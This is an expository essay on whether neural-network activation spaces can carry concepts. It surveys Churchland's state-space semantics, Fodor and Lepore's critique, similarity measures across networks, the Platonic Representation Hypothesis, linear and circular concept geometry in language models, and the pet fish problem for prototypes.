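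For the first experiment, Laakso and Cottrell kept 12 of the 61 readings and encoded the input in four ways, which they likened to the senses of different species. The "real" encoding gave each reading to one input unit as a number between 0 and 1. The "binary" encoding wrote each reading as eight binary digits, using 96 units in all, and the "gaussian" encoding spread each reading over five units. The "sequential" encoding replaced the readings with the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627, with one input unit per digit. Because the list was ordered by colour, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows and so on, the number still carried information about the sample's colour.

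They trained five networks on each encoding, each with three hidden units and different random starting weights. Networks with the same encoding developed very similar spaces, with correlations above 0.87. Correlations between networks with real, binary and Gaussian inputs were above 0.8. Networks with sequential inputs were somewhat less similar to the others.

Laakso and Cottrell also correlated the distances among the inputs themselves across encodings. To their surprise, the real and gaussian encodings had a correlation of nearly 1, and the binary encoding had a correlation of about 0.6 with each. Some of the agreement in the hidden layers may therefore have come from the inputs. The sequential encoding is the better test because it was almost uncorrelated with the others. Any agreement between the networks that used it and the other networks probably came from the colour names that all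 of them had to learn.

In the second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10 and trained the networks for less time. They compared two encodings, a real one with all 61 readings and a modified sequential one. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn. Among the rest, networks of different sizes had an average correlation of 0.934 on either encoding. Distances in the hidden layers had an average correlation of only 0.232 with distances among the real inputs and 0.333 with those among the sequential inputs, so the hidden layers had not just copied their inputs. Ten more networks with five hidden units and different starting weights also agreed closely, with average correlations of 0.929 for the real encoding and 0.944 for the sequential one.

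Across the two encodings, however, the correlation was only about 0.3, no higher than the correlation between a sequential network and its own raw input. Laakso and Cottrell thought the shorter training was the most likely reason, but they did not report a test of this. If the layout of the space determines meaning, the two groups had very different colour concepts, although both had learned to apply the same five names. The experiments therefore answer the objection that spaces with different axes cannot be compared, but they also suggest that networks can use words in the same way even when their geometries have little in common.

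### Matching states or matching meanings?

Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's work a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. Fodor and Lepore replied that it answered a different question. They had asked about a space whose axes stand for properties such as redness, but the axes of an activation space stand for neurons or units. Laakso and Cottrell had perhaps shown how two creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar neural states. Fodor and Lepore thought this was like explaining how jets and diesels can both be engines, and had nothing in particular to do with meaning. Churchland needs a further argument to get from similar neural states to similar contents, and they could not find one in his work.

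They support this with an example about rocks. One person has a space with only three axes, from hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light. Another has the same three axes and gives rocks the same position on them, but she also has axes for how animate and how abstract things are. She believes rocks are much more animate than turtles and at least as abstract as the natural numbers. The smaller space fits inside the larger one, but it would be odd to say the two people have similar concepts of a rock.

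The example works against Churchland's suggestion that we can look for a figure from a smaller space inside a larger one. It works less well against Laakso and Cottrell, who measure distances across all the axes at once. If the second thinker places rocks close to animals and numbers, those distances will be unusually short in her space. The correlation will then fall as long as animals and numbers are among the items compared, so Laakso and Cottrell's measure can detect the difference that Fodor and Lepore describe.

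This reply creates a problem because almost any difference of opinion will now change some distance between points. Two people will practically never have a correlation of exactly 1, and the method has no threshold score for sharing a concept. Francisco Calvo Garzón's *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* (2003) discusses this problem of "collateral information", the different things people know because they have led different lives. As Shea reports his argument, networks that learn from different samples, or from the same samples in a different order, will almost certainly arrange their points differently. Laakso and Cottrell's second experiment with colour networks makes the worry about order look less serious, because they shuffled the samples on every pass and networks with the same encoding still agreed closely. But all of these networks learned from the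 same samples, so the results do not address people with different experiences.

Fodor and Lepore think similarity is a poor substitute for identity in any case, and argue that it cannot explain truth, behaviour or how concepts combine. Fake diamonds are similar to diamonds, but someone who wants a diamond will not settle for a fake. Things are always similar in some respect, they say, and which respect it is can matter a great deal when we explain what people do. This seems right about two things that one person distinguishes. Churchland, though, needs similarity between two people's concepts of the same thing. A jeweller and her customer may place diamonds slightly differently among other stones, and both will still refuse a fake.

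The philosopher Nicholas Shea defends a version of Churchland's programme against the charge of confusing neurons with meanings. In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), he argues that Fodor and Lepore still assume that each hidden unit stands for a property, an assumption Churchland had given up by 1998. On Shea's own theory, clusters of points carry the content. A layer with three units and a layer with ten can sort the same samples into the same clusters, so an extra unit need not represent an extra property. If two networks have clusters and give the same outputs for the same samples, Shea thinks a high score shows that their clusters have the same contents. He doesn't think a high score is necessary for shared content, so the weak agreement in the second experiment doesn't count against his theory. On his theory, two networks might have a cluster for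 each of the five colours, arrange the clusters quite differently, and still have the same colour concepts.

Shea's defence succeeds partly because it relies less on geometry. On his account, the two networks share contents because they respond in the same way to the same samples. The sequential networks received no information about light, only numbers in a list, yet in the first experiment their spaces partly resembled those of networks that received the readings. So similar geometry alone doesn't settle whether their clusters were about colours or about stretches of the list. Churchland's 1998 statement, which Shea quotes, addresses this by making a point's content depend both on its position among the other points and on its causal relations to features of the environment. But once the account includes causal relations, Fodor and Lepore can repeat their question about why those relations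 don't determine content by themselves.

### What a high score can hide

A single correlation over thousands of distances can be high for uninteresting reasons. Adam Townsend repeated Laakso and Cottrell's colour experiments and got similar results, then applied the method to networks that learned to identify people from two sets of photographs. The California set had 8 pictures each of 10 people, and the Yale set had 11 pictures each of 15 people. Townsend correlated the distances among all the pictures, and also the distances among the people's prototypes and the distances among pictures of the same person.

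| Distances compared | California, 80 hidden units | Yale, 80 hidden units | California, 5–25 hidden units | Yale, 5–25 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Prototypes | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Same person | 0.66 | 0.87 | under 0.1 | 0.23 |

The networks correctly identified between 91 and 99 per cent of the pictures held back from training. By Laakso and Cottrell's measure, even the smaller networks were fairly similar to one another. But their arrangements of the people had almost nothing in common, and Churchland cared most about that part of the geometry.

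For example, suppose two networks each receive two pictures of Ann, two of Bea and two of Cat, and both place pictures of the same person 0.1 apart. In the first network, Ann's pictures are 1.0 from Bea's and 1.2 from Cat's, and Bea's are 1.1 from Cat's. In the second, Ann's are 1.2 from Bea's and 1.0 from Cat's, and Bea's are again 1.1 from Cat's. The networks rank the three pairs of people in opposite orders, so the correlation between their prototype distances is −1. Yet the correlation over all 15 pairs of pictures is about 0.94, because the large gap between same-person and different-person distances, which training required both networks to produce, outweighs the smaller differences.

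Training did little to make the small face networks any more alike, because the correct answer was a separate output unit for each person, which made every person equally different from every other. Networks may be more alike when they learn colours. Townsend also trained a wide range of networks on colour tasks and found consistent arrangements that matched the structure of human colour judgements. A shared layout seems more likely when the things being represented have a strong structure of their own and the task depends on it.

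Neuroscientists have an even harder matching problem, since they want to compare a model's units with single cells or with the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed a solution much like Laakso and Cottrell's. Researchers record how a brain and a model respond to the same stimuli, make a table of the distances between responses for each, and compare the two tables. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that such a table leaves out the roles of individual neurons, so researchers can compare animals with one another or a region of the brain with a layer of a network.

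The same omission makes the results easy to misread. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistaken inferences about mechanism could explain contradictory findings about whether networks see as primates do. Suppose every animal in a set of photographs stands on grass and every vehicle on a road. A brain that sorts the photographs by object shape and a network that sorts them by background would then produce similar tables of distances. Simple properties can also dominate the scores. According to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the field has a confusing surplus of competing methods and no settled answer to what it means for two neural systems to be alike.

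### One shared map for pictures and text?

The colour networks received the same samples and learned the same names, whereas a model trained only on images and a model trained only on text have much less in common. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that as such models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical representation of the world behind the images and the text. If they are right, two networks could share a map despite having different kinds of input and different training.

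*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) explains the measure behind this claim, called mutual k-nearest-neighbour alignment. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the 10 closest pictures in the image model's space, and for its caption, the 10 closest captions in the language model's space. The picture's score was the share of items that appeared in both lists, so 3 matches out of 10 gave 0.3. They then averaged the scores over all the pictures. Chance would give an average of about 0.01, since each list contains 10 of the other 1,023 items. They found that the average was higher for language models that were better at predicting text. The method still needs labels, because the researchers have to know which caption goes with which picture.

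They also had a theoretical argument, which *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) summarises. It concerns an idealised learner that places things close together if they tend to occur together. The similarity this learner assigns to two events a and b approaches their pointwise mutual information,

PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where p(a, b) is the probability that they occur together and p(a) and p(b) are their separate probabilities. The value is positive if a and b occur together more often than chance would produce. Since these probabilities belong to the events and not to any way of recording them, a learner that meets the events in pictures and one that meets them in text should arrive at the same similarities.

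*Proving and Improving* turns this idea into a theorem about when separately trained models learn the same representation. It assumes that both kinds of data depict the same world, and that the inputs each model learns to pair reflect the same relations between states of that world. The two models then solve the same problem in different coordinates, and their solutions match up to a rotation. Churchland also allowed his road map to be rotated. But real captions mention only a small part of what a picture shows, and the paper suggests that its theorem may explain why language models align only partly with vision models, and mostly through scale. A text network trained for the paper, with 109 million weights, aligned better with vision models than language models 660 times its size did. If this result holds, the kind of training may matter more for alignment than general ability does.

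Several re-measurements have weakened the original evidence. *Back into Plato's Cave* expanded the set of captioned pictures from 1,024 to a million and found that the link between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision models became much weaker. This makes sense if the models agree only on broad categories. A thousand pictures may include only a dozen dogs, so two models can agree about a dog's nearest neighbours just by grouping dogs together. When there are thousands of dogs in a million pictures, the models must also agree about which dogs are most alike.

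*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, that wide and deep networks can look similar by chance. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks offer 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks offer 2,304, so the larger pair has many more chances of a lucky match. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the items, so that each picture goes with a random caption, and recalculating the score. With 99 shuffles and the usual 5 per cent threshold, the critical value is the 95th lowest of the 100 scores, including the real one. They calibrate the real score against that value, and apply a version of the same correction when they report the best of many layer pairs.

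*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after the correction, the tendency of larger models to agree more largely disappeared on measures that compare whole spaces at once, but remained on measures that compare only neighbours. Larger models agreed more about which items lie closest to a given item, but showed no similar increase in agreement about how far away those neighbours are. *What Converges* cautions that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in how much of the space they cover.

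This matters for state-space semantics because Churchland's maps depend on distances. The corrected results support the idea that large models share something like a metro map, which keeps neighbouring stations next to each other but distorts the distances between them. They give less support to a shared road map, which would also preserve distances. Churchland could retreat to a theory on which neighbours fix meaning, but he would then lose some of what he wanted distances to explain, such as how far a marginal case lies from the prototype.

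*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that more capable language models, including newer ones, still align better with vision models if the captions are clean and informative. Separately trained image and language models can even align better than models trained to match pictures with text. But they align much less closely than two image models or two language models do, so the kind of data a network learns from still has a large effect on the map it forms.

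### Translating without labels

All these comparisons rely on researchers knowing which points in one network correspond to which points in the other. Churchland thought they usually wouldn't need to know this. According to Townsend, he believed the figure formed by one network's prototypes would generally fit onto the figure formed by another's in only one way, just as an irregular key fits its lock in only one position.

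Network C shows how this could go wrong. If we remove the labels and fit its four points onto network A's, the best fit pairs network C's hammer with network A's plum. The two shapes match almost perfectly, but the pairing mistranslates two of the four words. We would need experiments to find out whether this happens in large networks.

Jha and colleagues (2025) carried out such an experiment in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, using text-embedding models, which turn passages into vectors so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. They built a system called vec2vec that learns to translate one model's vectors into another's. Its training data contains vectors from both models but doesn't indicate which ones came from the same text. Each model has its own adapter, which feeds a shared network. After training, the system maps the two models' vectors for a given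 passage to nearly the same point in a common space, even if they started far apart.

To test a translation, Jha and colleagues ranked passages by how close their true vectors in the second model were to the translated one. They used 65,536 passages in batches of 8,192, so a random ranking would put the right passage at about rank 4,096 on average. In one translation into the space of a model called GTR, vec2vec ranked the right passage first 99 per cent of the time, with an average rank of 1.19. A naive baseline did no better than chance, with an average rank of about 4,169.

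A stronger baseline in the same test also shows how similarity scores can mislead. It used optimal transport, which pairs up two clouds of points with the least total mismatch. Its translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 with the true vectors, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Vec2vec scored only slightly higher, at 0.80. But the baseline almost never ranked the right passage first, and the right passage's average rank was about 2,774. If all the vectors in a space point in roughly similar directions, a translation can be close to the right vector and just as close to thousands of others. A later system, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses simpler, linear transformations for the same purpose.

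Jha and colleagues' result is the best support so far for Churchland's idea that we can match two spaces by their shape alone. It also makes the Nebraska problem look more manageable. Two text models presumably learn somewhat different facts from their training, yet enough of their structure agrees to find a passage's counterpart among thousands of candidates. But both models process text, and the test passages came from the same collection. A person and a machine, or two people with very different lives, might have much less structure in common.

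A successful translation also does not establish what the vectors are about. Vec2vec matches one model's vector for a passage about dogs with the other model's vector for the same passage. It would do so equally well if both models had mapped only how people write about dogs, so the experiment cannot distinguish a map of dogs from a map of writing about them.

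## Is a concept in a network a region, a direction or a curved surface?

Researchers can compare two activation spaces by the distances between points in each, without saying which part of either space is the concept of a dog. Churchland thought the concept was a region with a prototype near its centre. Many people who study language models take it to be a direction, and some have found concepts laid out on circles and other curves. If a concept is a region, it has a middle and an edge, so some members can be more typical than others, while a direction has neither and extends without limit.

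### Conceptual spaces

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed the region view in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). Each axis of his spaces is a quality dimension, meaning a quality by which people compare things, such as weight, temperature, pitch or taste. An object is a point and a concept is a region. Each axis of a network's activation space measures only the activation of one unit, so we cannot assume that the space is a conceptual space. It may still contain one if qualities such as sweetness increase along directions that combine many units.

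Gärdenfors also held that natural concepts occupy convex regions. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the concept of an apple is convex, and two equally sweet fruits weighing 100 and 200 grams both count as apples, then an equally sweet fruit weighing 150 grams does too. Someone who has met only a few members of a convex category can therefore fill in the cases between them. The average of the members must also lie inside the category, which rules out the earlier problem of a prototype falling in a gap between two clumps.

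### Prototypes and linear classifiers

Anyone who sorts by the nearest prototype gets convex regions automatically. Let x be an activation vector and let p and q be the prototypes of two categories. The vector x is nearer to p if

|x − p|² < |x − q|²

where |x − p| is the distance between x and p. Multiplied out, this becomes

|x|² − 2p·x + |p|² < |x|² − 2q·x + |q|²

where p·x is the dot product, the sum we get by multiplying the two vectors unit by unit and adding the results. The term |x|² cancels. Dividing the rest by −2 reverses the inequality:

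p·x − ½|p|² > q·x − ½|q|²

Each side is now a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, so the nearest-prototype rule is a linear classifier. For each category, the weights are the coordinates of the prototype p, and the constant is minus half the squared length of p.

The boundary between two categories is the flat surface halfway between their prototypes, where their scores are equal. If two points lie on p's side of this surface, so does every point on the straight line between them, because a weighted sum changes at a constant rate along a straight line. Each additional prototype adds another flat boundary, and p's category is the region on p's side of all of them, which must therefore be convex.

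In the toy network, the fruit prototype was (0.8, 0.8, 0.15) and the tool prototype was (0.15, 0.15, 0.8). The tomato's vector, (0.6, 0.5, 0.4), scores 0.94 − 0.65 = 0.29 for fruit and 0.49 − 0.34 = 0.14 for tools (rounded). Subtracting the tool score from the fruit score and dividing by 0.65 gives a simpler test, in which something is a fruit if unit 1 plus unit 2 minus unit 3 exceeds 0.475. The network's output unit computed the same sum with a threshold of 0.5, so it sorted almost exactly as if it had measured distances to two prototypes, although it stored no prototypes and measured no distances.

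We cannot recover the prototypes from the output unit, because any two points that mirror each other across the boundary would produce the same rule. The regions can also be convex without prototypes, since any classifier that picks the category with the highest weighted sum has convex regions, whatever its weights and offsets.

Most classification networks end in such a linear readout. So do language models, which score each word in their vocabulary by the dot product of the final activation vector with a vector for that word. The final activation vectors for which "dog" scores highest therefore form a convex region, and would do so even if the word vectors were random. If a network also sorts its inputs correctly, each category must fall inside its own convex region. Convex regions at the last layer are thus weak evidence for concepts, because they show little more than that the network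 succeeds at its task.

Earlier layers are a better place to look, because the layers after them could create curved boundaries there. A good test has to examine what the network does with points between the members of a category. Showing that no members of other categories lie among them isn't enough, because a flat boundary can easily separate a few points in a space with many axes, as the four toy pictures showed.

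### How sorting compresses a category

Churchland described in an idealised case how training draws the members of a category together. Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1995), in *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets*, measured the effect in networks with three hidden units. The inputs stood for 12 lines of increasing length. Each network first learned to reproduce its input, which gave a baseline distance between every pair of lines in the hidden layer. It then learned to name the lines as short, medium or long, four of each, while still reproducing its input. Across six ways of encoding the lines, with almost no exceptions, learning the names reduced the distances within categories and increased those between them.

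The prototype picture predicts this, but Harnad and colleagues explain it without prototypes. Training the networks only to reproduce lines pushed the 12 points far apart. Naming the lines then required flat surfaces that separated the three groups, so some points had to move. The learning rule also pushed points away from these boundaries, most strongly those closest to them. On this account, compression is a side effect of learning to separate the categories.

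Harnad and colleagues also tested whether the networks could fill in a category from its edges, by teaching them the names of only its two end members (lines 1 and 4, for example). The networks failed to name the lines in between correctly when each line activated a single input unit of its own, because all pairs of lines are then the same distance apart, √2, and line 2 is no closer to line 1 than line 12 is. They succeeded with a slightly blurred code in which longer lines activated more units. Without the blurring, the distance between lines 1 and 2 in this code is 1, and between lines 1 and 4 it is √3. Convexity helped these networks to generalise only when the input already placed the intermediate lines between the end members.

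Classification networks can take this compression much further. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites theoretical work from 2020 on "neural collapse", in which the categories in the final layer converge on the corners of a simplex, a figure like a triangle or tetrahedron with one corner per category. In the ideal case, all the corners are equally far apart and every member of a category lands on its corner. This layout works very well for sorting, but it can't serve as a map because it no longer encodes that dogs are more like cats than like lorries, or that one dog is more typical than another. Training that rewards only correct sorting can therefore produce very clear regions while destroying the distances that Churchland thought gave them meaning.

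### Concepts as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts are directions in activation space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found that people used this term for three different claims. The first is that subtracting the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen" gives roughly the same direction as subtracting "man" from "woman". The second is that a linear probe can detect a concept, and the third is that adding a vector to the activations changes one concept in the output without changing the others.

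The three claims are closely connected at the last layer. Let λ be the final activation vector, and let γ(queen) and γ(king) be the vectors with which the model scores those words. The probability of each word is proportional to the exponential of its score, so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

Suppose the difference between "queen" and "king" points in the same direction, d, as the difference between "woman" and "man". Then λ·d works as a probe for both pairs. If a vector has a positive dot product with d, adding it to λ makes the feminine word in each pair more likely. To leave the language of the output unchanged, the vector must also be perpendicular to the direction from English to French. Park and colleagues define a concept as something that can change in isolation, as sex and language can in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine".

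Their analysis raises a difficulty for state-space semantics. Suppose we multiply one coordinate of every word vector by 10 and divide the same coordinate of every final activation vector by 10. The dot products between the two sets of vectors stay the same, so the model gives every word the same probability as before. But the distances between words change, and some words may have new nearest neighbours. Any invertible linear transformation of the word vectors can be offset in the same way. Since training depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, it does not determine which distances are the right ones. If distances fix meaning, as Churchland holds, two models could respond identically to every text and still have different concepts in their final layers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses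 that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

Park and colleagues respond by choosing a way of measuring angles that puts concepts that can vary independently at right angles. They estimate it by rescaling the space until the vocabulary's vectors vary equally in every direction, but they admit they have no principle for choosing among such measures.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested whether 27 concepts correspond to directions in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion weights. For 26 of them, each word pair lined up with the direction estimated from the other pairs much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The direction from French to Spanish distinguished passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, while the direction from male to female did not. After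 the words "Long live the", adding enough of the male-to-female vector changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen".

This is good evidence that some contrasts are directions. But more than half of the 27 concepts were grammatical, such as the contrast between singular and plural. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, points out that the method needs pairs of single words, so it is unclear how it applies to a concept like truthfulness. A pair can also illustrate several contrasts at once. "King" and "queen" differ in sex, but also in their first letters and their rank in a pack of cards.

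### Categories and hierarchies

Most categories have no natural opposite, so pairs of words cannot define them. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives each category its own vector. In its theory, all words for animals have the same dot product with the animal vector, and all other words have a dot product of zero. If "dog" had a higher value than "cat", pushing the output towards animals would also make "dog" more likely relative to "cat", and the vector would represent a mixture of *animal* and *dog*. In this theory, a set of alternatives such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile forms a polytope, a solid figure with one alternative at each corner.

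The theory also predicts right angles between levels of a hierarchy. Pushing the output towards animals should not change the odds of a mammal relative to a reptile, which leads to

v(animal) · (v(mammal) − v(animal)) = 0

where v is the vector for each category. The mammal vector is therefore the animal vector plus something perpendicular to it. This does a job that Churchland gave to nested regions, since the layout encodes that mammals are animals.

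Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, a small language model, using 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind. They estimated each noun category's vector from 70 per cent of its words and tested it on the rest. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members of a category and 0 for other words, the held-back members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the word vectors, the average for held-back members fell to about 0.

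They also added the plant-to-animal vector to the model's final activations. On average, this raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 and changed the log odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. But the reptile-mammal change had a standard deviation of 1.22 across word pairs, and a change of that size multiplies or divides the odds by more than three. So the vector substantially changed the odds of reptile words over mammal words for some pairs.

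*Intricacies of Feature Geometry* argues that the right angles and polytopes mean little. It reports the same geometry for five categories of randomly chosen objects, and even for random, untrained word vectors. Joy and sadness also came out nearly perpendicular, though one would expect them to point in opposite directions. Two random vectors in a space with 2,048 dimensions, the number in Gemma-2B, are typically nearly perpendicular, with a cosine about 0.02 away from zero. Park and colleagues' rescaling pushes word vectors further towards right angles.

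A version of the critics' example shows that nonsense categories can satisfy the theory. Suppose a language has six words, a to f, whose vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Let "blegg" be a category containing a, b and c, and "lant" a category containing only a. By Park and colleagues' rules, the blegg vector is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) and the lant vector is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Subtracting the blegg vector from the lant vector gives (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0), which is exactly perpendicular to the blegg vector, as the theory requires of a hierarchy.

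The example doesn't explain the results on held-back words. If we estimate the blegg vector from a and b alone, we get (½, ½, 0, 0, 0, 0). Its dot product with c is zero, so we can't use it to identify c as a blegg. In Gemma-2B, a vector estimated from some mammals could be used to identify others. Park and colleagues also found that the right angles disappeared when they paired a category with a random parent, which the critics' general argument does not explain. The evidence that categories have directions therefore looks sound, but polytopes and right angles are much weaker evidence of anything the model has learned.

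*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) suggests that the hierarchy has a simpler source, namely how often words appear near each other in text. It uses these frequencies to predict that the directions in which word vectors vary most will first separate broad branches of a WordNet tree and then finer ones. The prediction does not require exact right angles, and it held for both simple word vectors and language models. This favours a layout in which related categories are close together, but one that comes from patterns in writing.

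### Are some members more typical?

In the exact version of Park and colleagues' theory, a penguin is as much a bird as a robin is, so typicality plays no role. They expect real models to match the theory only approximately, with members' values scattered narrowly around a common one. On their theory this scatter is an imperfection, whereas a prototype theorist would expect the most typical members to score highest, as apples would among fruit. To distinguish the two views, researchers would have to check whether the differences between members match people's typicality ratings, because average scores fit both.

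*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the distances between words in a language model are related to how the model uses them. The researchers tested eight models with 7 to 14 billion weights on 5,000 nouns. In one task, a model was given a word and 16 candidates, and chose the two most closely related in meaning. In the other, it produced five associations of its own. The researchers collected more than 17.5 million responses, treated words as similar if they led to similar responses, and compared these similarities with those between the models' activation vectors.

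The choices from a list matched the activations much better than the free associations did. They also improved predictions of similarity for words held back from the analysis, beyond what ordinary word vectors or the other models could achieve. This supports Churchland's view that distances are related to what a system does, though a correlation does not show that the distances cause the choices. The result also does not test typicality, since a dog and a leash are closely related but a leash is not a kind of dog.

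### Circles for days and months

Some concepts, such as the days of the week, don't fit on a line. If Monday is 1 and Sunday is 7, they are six steps apart, even though Monday follows Sunday. On a circle, each day can sit next to the days before and after it, and adding a day is a turn of 360/7 degrees, about 51. Two turns from Saturday lead to Monday, with no special rule for the end of the week.

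Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such shapes in language models. They challenged the idea that every feature is a single direction, but kept the idea that an activation vector is a sum of a few features out of many. In their version,

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where each f is a short list of numbers and each V places it in a small space of its own within the activation space. A feature that is a direction has only one number in its list, and a circle has two.

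Not every pair of numbers should count as one feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if it splits into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as different dog breeds might. A circle does not split in either way. On a circle of radius 1, if a point's first coordinate is 1, its second must be 0, but if the first is 0, the second must be 1 or −1. Rotating the axes does not remove this dependence.

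To find candidate multi-dimensional features, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. A dictionary of single directions can capture a circle only with many entries that point different ways in the same plane, so they grouped similar entries and examined each group together. In GPT-2, an older language model, they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. The days ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th out of 1,000 groups on a combined measure of irreducibility. They could not tell why they found so few other interpretable multi-dimensional features.

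They then asked models questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10, about as many as random guessing would get. So a model's activations can form a shape that suits a task without the model being able to use that shape for the task.

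Engels and colleagues intervened on the circle in the two better models. They trained a linear probe to place day number k at the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). During a run, they moved the activations to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the layer's activity to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations with those from a question about the other day. In Mistral 7B, they also tried points inside and outside the circle and found that the answer depended on the angle. For this task, then, a circle is a better description of what the model uses than a direction is.

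### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Engels and colleagues suspected that the circle might represent time continuously, covering the times between the seven days as well as the days themselves, because in Mistral 7B the phrase "very early on Monday" moved the activations towards Sunday and "very late" moved them towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in three models in *Spokes, not a Ring* and reached a different conclusion.

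Researchers averaged the activations for each day over many sentences and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they moved the activations for the day in equal steps around this curve at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's predictions changed little near each day and quickly in between, whereas equal steps on a continuous scale should have roughly equal effects. The areas of low sensitivity stretched inwards and outwards from the curve like seven spokes. Part of this pattern could arise because the vocabulary has separate words for the seven days, but a weaker version remained when the researchers excluded those words from the output.

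When Gupta and colleagues gave the model sentences that combined each day with 22 clock times, 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle. Clock times shifted the activations around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between days. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted them about as much as clock times did. When the researchers moved the activations around the circle towards the next day, the hour that the model predicted for a train hardly changed. The predicted hour changed by one or two hours when they moved the activations in the direction outside the circle that separated early from late times.

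Gupta and colleagues also checked whether ordinary writing produces activations that lie between those for different days. They took 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day, and found seven clusters with little between them. Different contexts shifted all seven clusters together but did not rotate them. Sentences that expressed uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either, because the uncertainty mainly moved activations along the spokes.

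These findings are compatible with the circle's success in calendar sums, which involve only whole days, but they count against reading every point on a fitted curve as a possible content. The same concern applies to other curved shapes, such as the helices that researchers have reported for numbers, because one can draw a smooth curve through any finite set of points.

The weekday results also support the region view better than convexity at the last layer could, because they come from an early layer, where the linear readout does not force the network to treat neighbouring points alike, and they include points between the observed activations. Each day has a region in which small changes to the activation have little effect, and the regions lie in calendar order around a circle. Each region also lies in a particular direction from the circle's centre, so a model's concept of Tuesday may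 be both a region and a direction, while its place in the week depends on a curve.

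## Can positions in a space combine into thoughts?

Regions, directions and circles may be good places to look for single concepts, but a thought combines several concepts in a particular arrangement. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. These thoughts have the same parts and differ only in which animal does the chasing. Adding activation vectors, the simplest way to combine them, loses this difference. If a network has the vector (2, 1) for a dog and (1, 3) for a cat, the sum is (3, 4) whichever animal chases the other.

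Combination is a test for concepts because people know a limited number of words but can understand an unlimited number of new sentences. The usual explanation is compositionality, meaning that the content of a whole depends on the contents of its parts and how they are arranged. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* gives the example of "Mary loves John", whose content depends on the content of "loves" but not of "neighbour". The parts must also keep their meanings from one combination to another. Fodor and Lepore point out that "brown" means the same in "brown dog" as in "brown cat". If it didn't, knowing the word would barely help someone understand a new phrase.

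### Pet fish

The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith raised the best-known difficulty for prototypes in 1981. They considered a rule from fuzzy set theory, which allows things to belong to a category to some degree. Under this rule, a thing's score in a combined category is the lower of its scores in the two original categories. If a guppy scores 0.7 as a pet and 0.8 as a fish, it scores 0.7 as a pet fish. But intuitively, a guppy is a better example of a pet fish than of either a pet or a fish.

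Averaging the prototypes does no better. If the typical pet scores 0.3 for bright colours and the typical fish scores 0.2, every average of the two lies between 0.2 and 0.3, while the typical pet fish might score 0.9.

Fodor and Lepore's *The red herring and the pet fish* (1996) argues that concepts can't be prototypes because prototypes aren't compositional and concepts must be, given that people can form an unlimited number of them. Osherson and Smith (in later work) and Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee had granted that this objection was probably right in the long run, but suggested that prototypes fail only in fairly exotic cases, which would be hard for any account of combination.

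A prototype theorist can say that people learn what pet fish look like by seeing them. But someone who has never seen an aquarium can understand the phrase "pet fish" without knowing that such fish are brightly coloured. Her understanding comes from her concepts of pets and fish, and it isn't the prototype of a pet fish.

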